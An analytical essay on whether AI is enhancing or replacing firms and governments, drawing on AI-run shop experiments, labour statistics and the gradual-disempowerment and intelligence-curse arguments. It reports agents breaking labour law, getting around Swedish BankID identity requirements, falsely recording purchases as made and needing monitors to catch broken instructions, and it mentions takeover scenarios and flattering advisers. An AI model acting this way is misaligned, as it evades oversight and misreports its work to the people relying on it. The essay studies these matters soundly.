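Hadfield and Koh also discuss a model of who should have the last word inside a firm. A decision passes along a chain, and each member may correct an error or introduce a new one. The member with the highest ratio of correction rate to new-error rate should go last. If a person corrects 60% of errors and introduces errors into 5% of correct decisions, the ratio is 12. An AI system that corrects 80% but introduces errors into 10% has a ratio of 8, so the person should go last, even though the AI corrects more errors. If the AI's rate of new errors falls to 5%, its ratio rises to 16 and it should go last.

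The person might still improve the result by checking earlier in the chain, but this isn't certain. Hadfield and Koh also cite a fact-checking experiment in which handing the whole job to AI worked better than combining AI with people.

### A small refrigerator in San Francisco

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude chose the products, set the prices, decided when to restock and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. Employees of Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, filled the shelves and posed as the wholesaler without telling Claude.

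The shop lost money, largely because Claude was too obliging and didn't check its costs. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. Its steepest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After one of them questioned this, Claude said it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

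Anthropic thought better tools and models could fix most of these failures, and the second phase largely supported this. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes how Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave the shopkeeper a customer database, a web browser and a record of what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was making it follow procedures, such as looking up the cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. By the end of the year there were also machines in New York and London. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business made a profit every week from October 2025.

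Anthropic concluded that bureaucracy matters, because procedures and checklists preserve what a business has learned from past mistakes. The AI shopkeeper improved after people gave it records, rules and a clearly defined job, as a well-run firm would give a new employee. This fits the view that AI needs something like an institution around it, though it doesn't show that people have to staff that institution.

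Anthropic also appointed a second agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. This is limited evidence of a risk in the automated firm Patel imagines, in which copies of one model manage each other.

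The profits also depended on favorable conditions. Anthropic's staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts, and people still delivered the goods, approved purchases and stopped some bad decisions. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids, and the shopkeeper offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal tested the system in their own newsroom and talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

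### A gift shop and a café

Andon Labs then gave an AI agent the harder task of running a physical shop. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent built on Claude. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff after about 20 video interviews. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, but the company ran the experiment to find out what agents can't yet do.

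Five months after the shop opened in April 2026, just over $60,000 of its budget remained. It had taken in about $20,000, and running the AI had cost about the same, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The true loss was probably larger than the $40,000 drawn from the budget, because Andon Labs very likely paid some of the costs separately. Five months' rent and the AI bill come to $57,500. Even if the shop spent all its revenue as well as the $40,000, it would have had only about $2,500 left for stock and two employees' wages.

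Many new shops lose money in their first months, so these figures don't show how a human manager would have done. But some of the loss seems to be Luna's fault. For example, it priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48, when the book normally sells for $25.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson described such businesses as having no human decision-makers. But people helped decide the shop's first dismissal. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Staff at Andon Labs told Luna to search its records for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed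 the recommendation and carried it out.

Andon Labs is also the legal employer of the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes an automatic monitor that alerts the company when Luna breaks its instructions. Staff have had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labor law.

The clerks do more than the physical work. One of them, Felix, told *IEEE Spectrum* "it's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to look for something in the back because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. He still considers Luna a decent manager, especially when employees need time off. The shop would have to close without the clerks, who could probably order stock themselves if Luna disappeared.

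Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar trouble. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of how its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reports that Mona spent about $38,000 in the first months and took in $9,000. Andon Labs then switched Mona from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut the excessive orders. Since changing the model made such a difference, the café's early losses are a poor guide to how agents will perform in a year or two.

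Some problems would have remained even with a better model. In Sweden, signing a contract or dealing with an authority usually requires BankID, a digital identity tied to a citizen's personal number. Mona couldn't have one and had to find ways around the requirement. Rules like this keep a person involved however capable the agent is, at least until someone changes them.

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that Andon Labs presents the café as a controlled experiment. The experiment would be more informative if the company also ran a similar café with a human manager. Petersson has suggested that large companies could do something close to this by letting an AI run a shadow copy of the business to see where it fails.

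Petersson estimated in June that AI could already run a vending-machine company, and might be two years from running something like Walmart and five years from running health care. The last two figures are guesses, and an experiment at Fortune magazine gives a reason for caution. An agent called Vendo took orders from about 25 journalists for a conference. With dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before, though the goods arrived in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent is very good at a single task but struggles with a hundred in parallel, which is far fewer than a retailer the size of Walmart has.

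### What does success on freelance projects show?

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on individual freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra.

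The rise matters more than it might seem, because people have to check the agent's work and redo what fails. Suppose a client has ten projects, each of which takes a person ten hours to do and one hour to check. Without AI, the work takes 100 hours. With an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time, it takes 107.5 hours, ten for checking and 97.5 for redoing the failures. With one that succeeds 41.3% of the time, the total falls to about 69 hours. In this example, an agent saves time once it succeeds more than 10% of the time, a threshold the best models passed within about a year.

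But someone has to do much of a firm's work before a freelance project can begin. The client has already noticed a need, written instructions, provided the files and agreed on a price. A firm also has to find clients, decide which jobs to refuse and keep its promises for months. Luna's forgotten attendance policy was a failure at this longer-term work, which the index doesn't measure.

The risk of failure also grows when one project depends on another. If a product needed ten projects to succeed, and each had an independent 41.3% chance, all ten would succeed about once in 7,000 attempts. Real firms do better because they catch failures and try again. An AI company could also accept only the kinds of project its agents do well. An average score of 41.3% is therefore compatible with AI firms being profitable in a few trades and failing in many others.

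### Agents that buy things for one person

Some AI agents already act for individual customers. Fortune reported that OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, 2026. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, sometimes without being asked. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that people in the US and Canada had set up more than 10 million accounts in six weeks for Muse, a competitor to Dots.

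In Coase's terms, such agents make markets cheaper for households to use. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to catch on first where people already hire someone to search or negotiate for them, as in real estate and recruitment. A real estate broker could therefore lose work to an AI agent even if the house, the seller and the bank stay the same.

Even if the agents become popular, they may not choose well, because people may accept decisions of similar or even lower quality if they save enough effort, as Shahidi and colleagues note. Quality should suffer more when a person's wishes are harder to describe. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the age of the building. In a model of matching that Hadfield and Koh discuss, people who care about enough different things do better by meeting two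 candidates in person than by letting imperfect AI copies of themselves search through an unlimited number.

The number of accounts also doesn't show how much people have delegated, because each user counts as one account however they use the agent. A user who asks an agent to draft an email and then edits it is getting assistance. If the agent decides that the email is necessary and sends it, the user has delegated the decision.

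### What do the national statistics show?

HRD America reported that in November 2026 US unemployment was 4.0%, hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000, a change far smaller than the survey's margin of error. Unemployment this low would need explaining if AI had taken over most production.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Fortune report in December. That is about 5,000 a month, less than 0.5% of the well over a million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. The count could overstate AI's effect on jobs, because blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales. It could also understate the effect, because it leaves out companies that stop hiring, say, junior designers without laying anyone off. Goldman does think AI is holding down employment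 in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its trend. That is more than the number of layoffs, but a dismissed copywriter can't easily become an electrician, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

**Productivity**, meaning output per hour of work, can't distinguish enhancement from replacement, because both can raise it. If a firm's 100 employees use AI to produce twice as much in the same hours, its productivity doubles. Its productivity also doubles if it dismisses 50 of them and uses AI to keep output the same. Even a large rise in national productivity would not show which of these was happening.

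The labor share adds some information because it falls when output per hour grows faster than hourly pay, adjusted for the prices of what businesses sell. The record low in the third quarter of 2026 therefore shows that pay has not kept up with productivity, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed to a decline that began decades ago. Replacement and weak bargaining power for workers would both lower the labor share.

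**Surveys of firms** mostly don't separate assistance from delegation, though in principle they could. *The Agentic Economy* draws on statistics from Eurostat and the OECD and on a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. All point to growing use of AI, although they cover different groups and define use differently. The paper distinguishes firms that use AI tools from firms that let software choose, carry out and check economic actions, and acknowledges that its data don't directly measure full delegation. Measuring it would require records of which tasks firms delegate, how often people override the AI and what its errors cost, and no such data exist worldwide.

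A yes-or-no survey question about whether AI runs a business wouldn't be enough, because people at the same business might answer differently. At Andon Market, the owner might say that AI runs the shop, while the clerk might say that he runs it himself.

### Could replacement be under way unseen?

National statistics would probably miss the early stages of replacement. Established firms take years to reorganize, as factory owners did with electricity, and they can reduce their staff slowly by not filling vacancies. Petersson thinks the bigger threat to established firms is new companies with no human staff. If such companies produced 0.1% of output today and doubled their share every year, they would produce only about 3% after five years, but about half after nine.

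Growth can also stay ordinary while AI takes over many tasks, because the remaining tasks limit total output. Some of what AI produces is never counted in output figures. A person who uses a chatbot instead of paying an accountant may be better off, but measured output falls.

Ordinary economic statistics are weak evidence against replacement, because they are more likely if AI has remained a useful tool. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that replacement has begun. They expect the statistics to look ordinary with 80% probability if it has, and 95% if it hasn't. After seeing ordinary statistics, they should lower their estimate to about 27%. The lag explains why the estimate shouldn't fall much further, but gives no reason to raise it. Anyone who believes that replacement has begun needs other evidence, such as a group of AI-run firms that make money after paying all their costs.

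### The four tests for the whole economy

Nobody knows what share of the economy's tasks AI does, but we can make a generous guess at what it could do. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that work people could do remotely on a computer earns about a third of all income. If AI could do 41.3% of that work, as it can with the freelance projects, it could do about 14% of all work measured by income. The projects may not be typical, and AI's share is probably much higher inside AI companies. But firms haven't given AI all the work it could do, so its actual share across the economy is likely to be well below 14%.

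Workers still receive more than half of the income from American businesses outside farming. The rest goes to the owners of all kinds of property, including land, trucks and patents, and AI accounts for only part of that share. The income test therefore also suggests that people are still the main producers, though income can reflect scarcity rather than contribution.

The removal test shows most clearly that existing institutions and the people in them are still the main producers of economic output, by a wide margin. Losing all AI systems tomorrow would badly disrupt software companies and any firm that had reorganized around AI. After adjusting, though, the economy could run much as it did in 2022, when generative AI had barely entered the workplace and output was not dramatically smaller. Losing human workers would stop farms, hospitals and power stations within days, and data centers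 soon after.

People also set the direction of most economic activity, including in the AI-run businesses. Luna chose which books to sell, but Andon Labs decided to open the shop, told Luna to make a profit, and kept the shop open when it made no profit. Personal agents take over smaller choices, such as which seller to buy from or when to send an email. Users who notice what their agents are doing can still overrule them or disconnect their accounts.

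## Would institutions that no longer need people still serve them?

People can't disconnect a tax office or an army the way a user can disconnect a personal AI agent, so they influence such institutions by voting, striking, withholding taxes and refusing to fight. Most of these methods work only because the institution needs something from people. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could end that need and that people would then lose much of their influence, a loss they call gradual disempowerment.

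### Losing influence without a takeover

The argument has five premises:

1. Governments, markets and other large institutions serve people reasonably well, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by being necessary as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
3. AI will become able to do most of the work for which institutions need people.
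4. Competition pushes each institution to use AI for this work, because one that keeps slower and more expensive people falls behind its rivals.
5. When people lose influence in one part of society, they find it harder to defend their influence in the others.

If all five are true, people could permanently lose control of the institutions that govern their lives.

People benefit from being needed, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human labor. A government that lets its workers starve loses output, taxes and recruits, so even a callous one has reasons to feed them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives the welfare state as an example. Advanced economies introduced pensions, unemployment insurance and public health care to prevent the socialist revolutions that industrialization threatened to provoke. Carvalho argues that if AI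 and robots replaced workers and soldiers, economic and political elites would have an incentive to undo these reforms, though he considers this an unlikely worst case.

Culture has depended on human labor in a similar way. An ideology that left its followers unable to work would usually have died out with them or lost ground to those of more productive neighbors. Such an ideology could survive much longer if AI did the work. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, considers this one of the argument's best points, although he rejects much of the rest.

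Gradual disempowerment has no decisive moment and doesn't require an AI system that seeks power. In more familiar accounts of AI catastrophe, such a system hides its aims and then suddenly seizes control. Here, a ministry might replace its caseworkers with AI to shorten queues, a broadcaster might use AI scripts because they cost less, and an army might buy drones to spare its soldiers. Each step could be legal and popular. Testing AI systems for hidden ambitions wouldn't prevent this, because it can happen even if they have none.

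*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how people could lose influence inside an agency. Once AI can make a decision in a second, a committee that meets monthly looks like an expensive delay, and a manager who wants to cut costs has a good reason to abolish it. The agency's statistics include the delay but few of the mistakes the committee prevents.

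If people lose influence in one part of society, they could then lose it in others. Suppose AI takes over most office jobs in a country. Unions lose members and have less to spend on elections, while AI companies have more. AI also writes most of the news and entertainment, which makes handing decisions to AI seem normal. The legislature is therefore under less pressure to protect the jobs that remain. But Davidson points out that the same links between parts of society could help people keep their influence, since they start out with money, votes and control over what they watch. The links can speed up a loss of influence, but something else has to start it.

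### Living on AI as other states live on oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a state funded by AI with one funded by oil. It argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people earn them money, and people can threaten their hold on power. A state that taxes its citizens' incomes gains from good schools because educated people earn more, while an oil state can sell its oil even if its citizens are uneducated. In *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, the economist Jeffrey Frankel describes the political side of this "resource curse", in which a government that controls oil doesn't have to raise taxes and so has no need to foster democracy.

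Drago and Laine expect an "intelligence curse" once states get most of their revenue from companies that make or use AI. Many parents will still want human teachers, for example, but a government may not want to pay for schools whose pupils will never earn a taxable wage. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the resource curse in oil states. Oil runs out, which gives those states a reason to prepare their people for other work, and they still need people to staff their ministries and army. AI would keep improving and could eventually fill those posts too.

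In the near term, the US government has some reason to keep people employed. It taxes wages at higher rates than income from capital. If AI shifts income from workers to owners, tax revenue could therefore grow more slowly than the economy, according to Yale Budget Lab modeling cited in Cognizant's *AI and the future of public services under fiscal pressure* (2026).

Suppose a country with an output of 100 pays 60 of it in wages and taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. It collects 26, of which 18 comes from workers. AI then raises output to 150 and halves the labor share to 30%. Revenue grows by only a third, to 34.5, while output grows by half. The government could make up the difference by raising taxes on profits, but it would then depend even less on workers, whose taxes have already fallen from 69% to 39% of revenue.

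The evidence from resource-rich countries is more mixed than the name "curse" suggests. By Drago and Laine's own figures, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Yet Norway is a rich democracy, while almost three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine suggest that state revenues like those of resource-rich countries would be a sign that the intelligence curse was taking hold, but Norway would show that sign too. They also stress that Congo has $24 trillion worth of unmined minerals, but these earn the government nothing while they stay in the ground, so they can't have freed it from needing taxpayers.

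The usual explanation is that Norway, unlike Congo, had strong institutions before it found oil in 1969. A reader objects in a comment on *The Intelligence Curse* that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. The objection seems right. Norway is also weaker evidence for optimism than it looks, because it still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs its people to work. It shows that a democracy can survive a large oil income, but not that one could survive if it no longer needed its citizens.

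Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a more similar pair, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat then ruled each for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while a small group around the president kept the oil money. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began in the 1990s, long after Oman's.

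Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by how threatened rulers feel. Rulers want above all to stay in power, so they spend money on their people when they see a threat. Oman's Sultan Qaboos, for example, came to power in 1970 during an armed rebellion. If this explanation is right, rulers would still have a reason to provide for people whose work they no longer need, as long as those people could overthrow them. The most important question about AI may then be whether it can replace soldiers and police, rather than office workers, because an autocrat today needs thousands of people who are willing to shoot at a crowd, and they sometimes refuse.

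Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, says the experience of the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway doesn't support one version of the resource curse, the idea that oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing. Even if he is right, resource wealth could still make governments less responsive to their citizens.

### Does AI advise or decide in government?

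In 2025 and 2026, governments used AI mainly to answer questions and review documents. Kannan's *What happens when AI moves from assisting to acting autonomously* distinguishes between AI that assists an official and AI that performs part of the administrative process itself. India's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot only gives information, answering more than 8,000 questions a day from farmers about subsidies, crop insurance and credit, in 11 languages. A wrong answer could cost a farmer money, but the chatbot doesn't decide who gets a payment.

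South Korea's AI Government24 goes slightly further, because it recommends services and helps people start applying. Cognizant, which sells AI services to governments, reports that the assistant handled 30 million conversations between March 9 and June 20, 2026, and that 54.9% of users chose a service it recommended and went on to the application. A 70-year-old living alone asked in everyday language, with a spelling mistake, what benefits the government offered. The assistant suggested care and employment support, and the person applied on the spot. The pilot's count of 28.48 million "cumulative users" probably includes many people several times, since it is more than half the country's population and nearly matches the number of conversations. Still, this looks like a case of AI making an institution serve people better. The assistant has some power over which benefits people hear about,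 though it doesn't approve applications.

Virginia used AI agents to scan its regulations. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, the state cut permit processing time by nearly 80% and found more than $1.4 billion in annual savings. Virginia had begun cutting regulations in 2022, before it used the agents, so some of these gains probably came from officials' work rather than AI. In Boston, the chief information officer uses an agent built by Anthropic to analyze city data and inform policy. In both cases the agents advise officials, though advising them on which rules to drop comes close to lawmaking.

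Governments may soon give AI more authority. PYMNTS reports that more than half of US federal agencies plan to try out AI agents, while fewer than a third have a framework for overseeing them or a documented procedure for shutting them down. Abu Dhabi aims to become what Deloitte consultants call the world's first "AI-native government". In Al Hammadi's *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*, one of the consultants says officials will continue to set policy and remain accountable for how government operates. But Deloitte was presenting its own AI products to the government at the time, so this is a supplier's promise and doesn't show how officials will behave once the agents are working.

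DOGE, the American project Elon Musk led in 2025, shows that people can lose their jobs before AI is ready to do them. It cut the federal workforce and used language models and agents for a wide range of tasks, often very badly, according to Farrell and Shalizi. One of the two asked someone close to the project whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. This is one anecdote about one person, and the cuts had many causes, but it means that a mistaken forecast could remove people from government, as could competition and real gains in efficiency.

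### Which parts of governing are information processing?

Government officials carry out orders, but they also spend much of their time settling conflicts between aims that nobody has ranked, and most government work involves some of both. Farrell and Shalizi, who regard AI as a "social technology" like markets and bureaucracy, object to the idea that a government is a machine for carrying out its leader's orders. People who hold that idea see officials as a source of delay and distortion, and expect AI agents to carry out the same orders faster and more faithfully.

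| Work | Information to process | Conflict to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Advising on benefits | Which programs match a person's situation | Little, if the rules are clear |
| Reviewing regulations | Which rules overlap or contradict each other | Whether a rule's protection is worth its cost to businesses |
| Reading public comments | What thousands of letters say | Whose objections to act on |
| Joint military planning | What each service means by its terms | Which service gets the money and the command |
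| Wartime production | How much steel and labor is available | How much to leave for civilians |

The documented deployments are mostly in the middle column, as one would expect, since language models are good at this kind of work. For instance, the US armed services use the same words differently, which causes so many coordination failures that the Defense Department has a program to standardize terms. A model could translate between the services. Farrell and Shalizi expect the benefits to outweigh the costs, but some of the differences in vocabulary reflect real differences in how the services operate, and an easy translation could hide those until an operation goes wrong.

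How an institution processes information can also affect how much influence people have. A model that summarizes public comments finds the common themes easily but tends to miss a letter that describes a problem nobody had thought of. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who thinks such letters are much of what makes consulting the public worthwhile. An agency that starts using a model to read every letter could therefore learn less from the public than it did before.

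The work in the right-hand column is harder to hand over to AI. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to choose between military and civilian needs. A computer could have estimated how many fewer refrigerators could be made for each extra tank, but not how much civilian hardship the tank was worth. People disagree about that, and those who lose will accept the decision only if they accept the authority of whoever made it. AI could propose a compromise, perhaps a good one, but improving the model would not give it that authority.

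This is a good reason to expect AI to govern badly on its own. It is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument doesn't depend on AI governing well. A leader might prefer obedient agents to officials who use their judgment. Dean Ball wrote in 2025, before becoming the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, that executives' orders lose some fidelity at each level of an organization, whereas millions of agents could act on an order in unison. He also noted that people were building this technology just as Republicans were promoting theories of absolute presidential authority over the executive branch. Officials who are slow to carry out orders are often just inefficient, but some know local conditions that the leader doesn't, and some are refusing an illegal order.

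Farrell and Shalizi doubt that leaders would get this much control. China's central government has long judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, which the officials have learned to manipulate. If language models wrote the reports, officials could manipulate the documents that the models read. Authoritarian governments also have little data from which to predict unrest, because people are afraid to protest. The US undersecretary of defense for research wants Pentagon employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defense strategy. Such checks could keep everyone following official policy but also make it harder to notice that the policy is wrong.

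AI could weaken citizens without strengthening the people at the top, because a minister might understand an agency's decision to end someone's benefits no better than the person who lost them.

### Do votes and property depend on being useful?

Davidson's main objection is that humans would still own the AI systems and other capital if their labor became worthless, so income from AI would go to those owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between them could drive their pay down to the cost of running them. If it didn't, governments could tax their income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Owners could also use AI to invest, so they wouldn't have to understand the new economy to profit from it.

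This works much better for people who already have capital. Suppose ten people produce 100 and each earns 6 in wages. The other 40 goes to the owners of capital, and one of the ten owns 90% of the capital. The other nine together receive 58% of all income, an average of about 6.4 each. If AI then raises output tenfold and wages disappear, the nine receive an average of about 11.1 each from their 10% of the capital. Their average income has risen, but their share of all income has fallen from 58% to 10%, and any of them who owned no capital now have no income.

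Davidson accepts this and expects power to become concentrated among a few people, but he doubts that AI would leave everyone powerless. Only a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and he can't see why they would give up control to AI that does what they want, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. He guesses that this outcome is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. One possible answer is that leaders may choose to be rich and powerful now and let AI take over later, since people often neglect long-term problems. But nearly all of them would have to make that choice, so Davidson's argument is probably stronger, though most people would still lose power in the future he expects.

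**Rights on paper** also need someone to enforce them. People who lose their savings today can usually still work, but if wages disappeared, everyone without other income would have only the state to protect them, as some pensioners do now. Carvalho mentions Japan's samurai, whose swordsmanship became worthless once conscripted peasants had rifles. In 1876 the government ended their hereditary stipends and their right to wear swords in public. Retired people are evidence that people can keep their rights without working, since they vote and draw pensions in every rich democracy. But those democracies still need the pensioners' children and grandchildren to work, so we don't know how retired people would fare in a country where hardly anyone worked.

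A right can also outlast the power behind it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king doesn't decide what it collects or how to spend the money. Elections could continue in the same way while AI systems did the governing. But English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Their opponents beheaded Charles I in 1649 and drove James II out in 1688, so the monarchy's history is poor evidence that people would lose their power without a fight.

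### An advocate in every pocket

AI could also give citizens more power against institutions. Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* describes how its author asked an AI agent whether his house was in a fair local tax band. The agent found that the band was higher than those of all his neighbors. It could also have compared floor areas and sale prices, then written and submitted an appeal, all for about 12 pence. Many public services stay affordable because they are so slow and confusing that eligible people give up. An agent can keep working through the forms, so it could help people claim what they are already legally entitled to.

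AI may already be helping people make more claims on institutions. Appeals over British welfare benefits have risen by more than 60% since 2022, when the first AI tools for writing them appeared. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, and a return to normal after the pandemic could explain part of it. If AI is responsible, it has given the tribunals that hear these appeals more work rather than making people irrelevant to the courts.

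This protection has limits because it depends on rules that the state can change. If many more people win their appeals and the budget stays the same, the government can tighten eligibility. Institutions will also have AI, and theirs may be better. Today a person who sues a large company can sometimes win with a cleverer lawyer, because both sides rely on human brains. If the outcome comes to depend on how much compute each side can afford, the company will usually have the advantage. Its agents can also share information and pursue one strategy, while thousands of citizens' agents serve people who want different things.

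People might also choose bad AI advisers. Davidson tried to build the strongest case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, and many people prefer an AI that flatters them to one that warns them. Some people still pay for an honest AI, but the rest dismiss their warnings as an attack. Davidson remains skeptical, partly because people who followed bad advice would visibly do worse and others would copy those who flourished. Such copying should protect people from an adviser that ruins its users within a year, but it's less likely to prevent a slow loss of political influence that affects everyone at once.

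AI advisers help most when an institution is ignoring a person's clear right, and less when the dispute is about what the rights should be.

### Were institutions ever on people's side?

Another objection is that institutions never served people as well as the argument assumes. British services that rely on exhausting their applicants employ people, answer to voters and depend on taxes, yet they still fail many of the people they are meant to help. The failure was much worse in China under Mao, even though the state needed its peasants as farmers and soldiers. Farrell and Shalizi recount that provincial officials exaggerated the harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

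This refutes the idea that being needed is enough to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues don't have to claim that much, since their first premise is only that institutions serve people fairly well on the whole. A government that starves its farmers eventually runs out of food itself, while one that relied on AI instead of farmers would not, so being needed could still make disasters rarer or help to end them.

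The objection does weaken the argument in another way. If a bureaucracy already treats people badly, replacing it could be an improvement even if people have less say in its replacement. Davidson thinks that refusing to hand decisions to AI could be a serious mistake if the AI is more competent and genuinely has people's interests at heart, since human officials can be selfish and narrow-minded. But that condition is demanding, because an AI system that reliably follows its ministry's instructions serves the ministry, which may not be the same as serving the public.

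### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario leaves out conflict. In their account, each loss of influence leads to further losses, and nothing counteracts them. Jedlička considers this implausible because people notice what is happening to them and organize. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people may or may not choose to walk through. Jedlička expects some of the largest disruptions to come before advanced AI does, as people react to the prospect of it. He calls such a break a "social singularity" and compares the process to a bank run, in which customers who expect a failure cause one by withdrawing their money.

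Mathematicians protested against AI companies within months of the first major results, which supports part of this. OpenAI released its October papers anyway, so the protest is evidence that people resist, but not that resistance works. Expectations can also work against people, as in the DOGE anecdote.

Davidson argues that because gradual disempowerment is slow, people will be able to study it as it develops and, with AI's help, respond better than they could now. That is reasonable as long as people still have some leverage when they decide to act. A general strike in 2026 would bring most countries to a halt within days, but if AI could run the power stations, the ports and the police, a government could wait for the strikers to give up.

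## What would each outcome ask of people and of institutional design?

People can change institutions most easily while those institutions still depend on them, which probably means before anyone knows whether AI will improve institutions or replace them. Some reforms would help either way, but others would waste money or do harm if the forecast behind them turned out wrong.

### If people remain the main producers

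Under enhancement, people choose the questions, check the results, do the physical work that machines can't, and answer for mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues, who want AI agents and scientists to trade in a common market, expect the scientist to become a "principal" who commissions work from agents and takes responsibility for it. A biologist in that position might choose which of forty proposed experiments to fund, then investigate why one of them failed. Universities and journals reward little of this today. Reviewers mostly work for free, and hiring committees look mainly at original papers.

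Tomašev and colleagues would pay for replication with money that discoveries earn. When a finding begins to earn license fees, part of the money is held in escrow, where the discoverer can't yet draw on it. The market then offers an independent laboratory a bounty to repeat the experiment, and releases the escrowed money if the repeat succeeds. Laboratories are drawn at random and aren't told whose work they are checking, so they and the discoverer can't easily agree to split the proceeds. If the repeat fails, everyone who has built on the finding is notified.

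Repeating every experiment would be expensive, but repeating only a few can make worthless findings profitable. Suppose an operator can produce a worthless finding for $1,000 and earn $20,000 from it unless a checker catches it. If checkers test one finding in ten, the operator makes an average profit of $17,000. Removing that profit would require the operator to lose a deposit of $170,000 at every failed check. A large company could put down that much, but a small university group couldn't. If checkers tested half the findings, a deposit of $18,000 would be enough. Paying for more checks is therefore fairer than demanding bigger deposits, especially as honest laboratories sometimes fail a check by bad luck. For research that never earns a fee, a funding agency would have to pay the checkers.

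Credit is harder to redesign. Publishers don't accept AI systems as authors because the systems can't take responsibility for a paper, and their lists of contributors have no good category for a person who supervises agents or sets their limits. Tomašev and colleagues propose a permanent, machine-readable record of who did what and which results each finding was based on. If a discovery later earned money, software would divide the money among the people, data providers and AI developers in the record.

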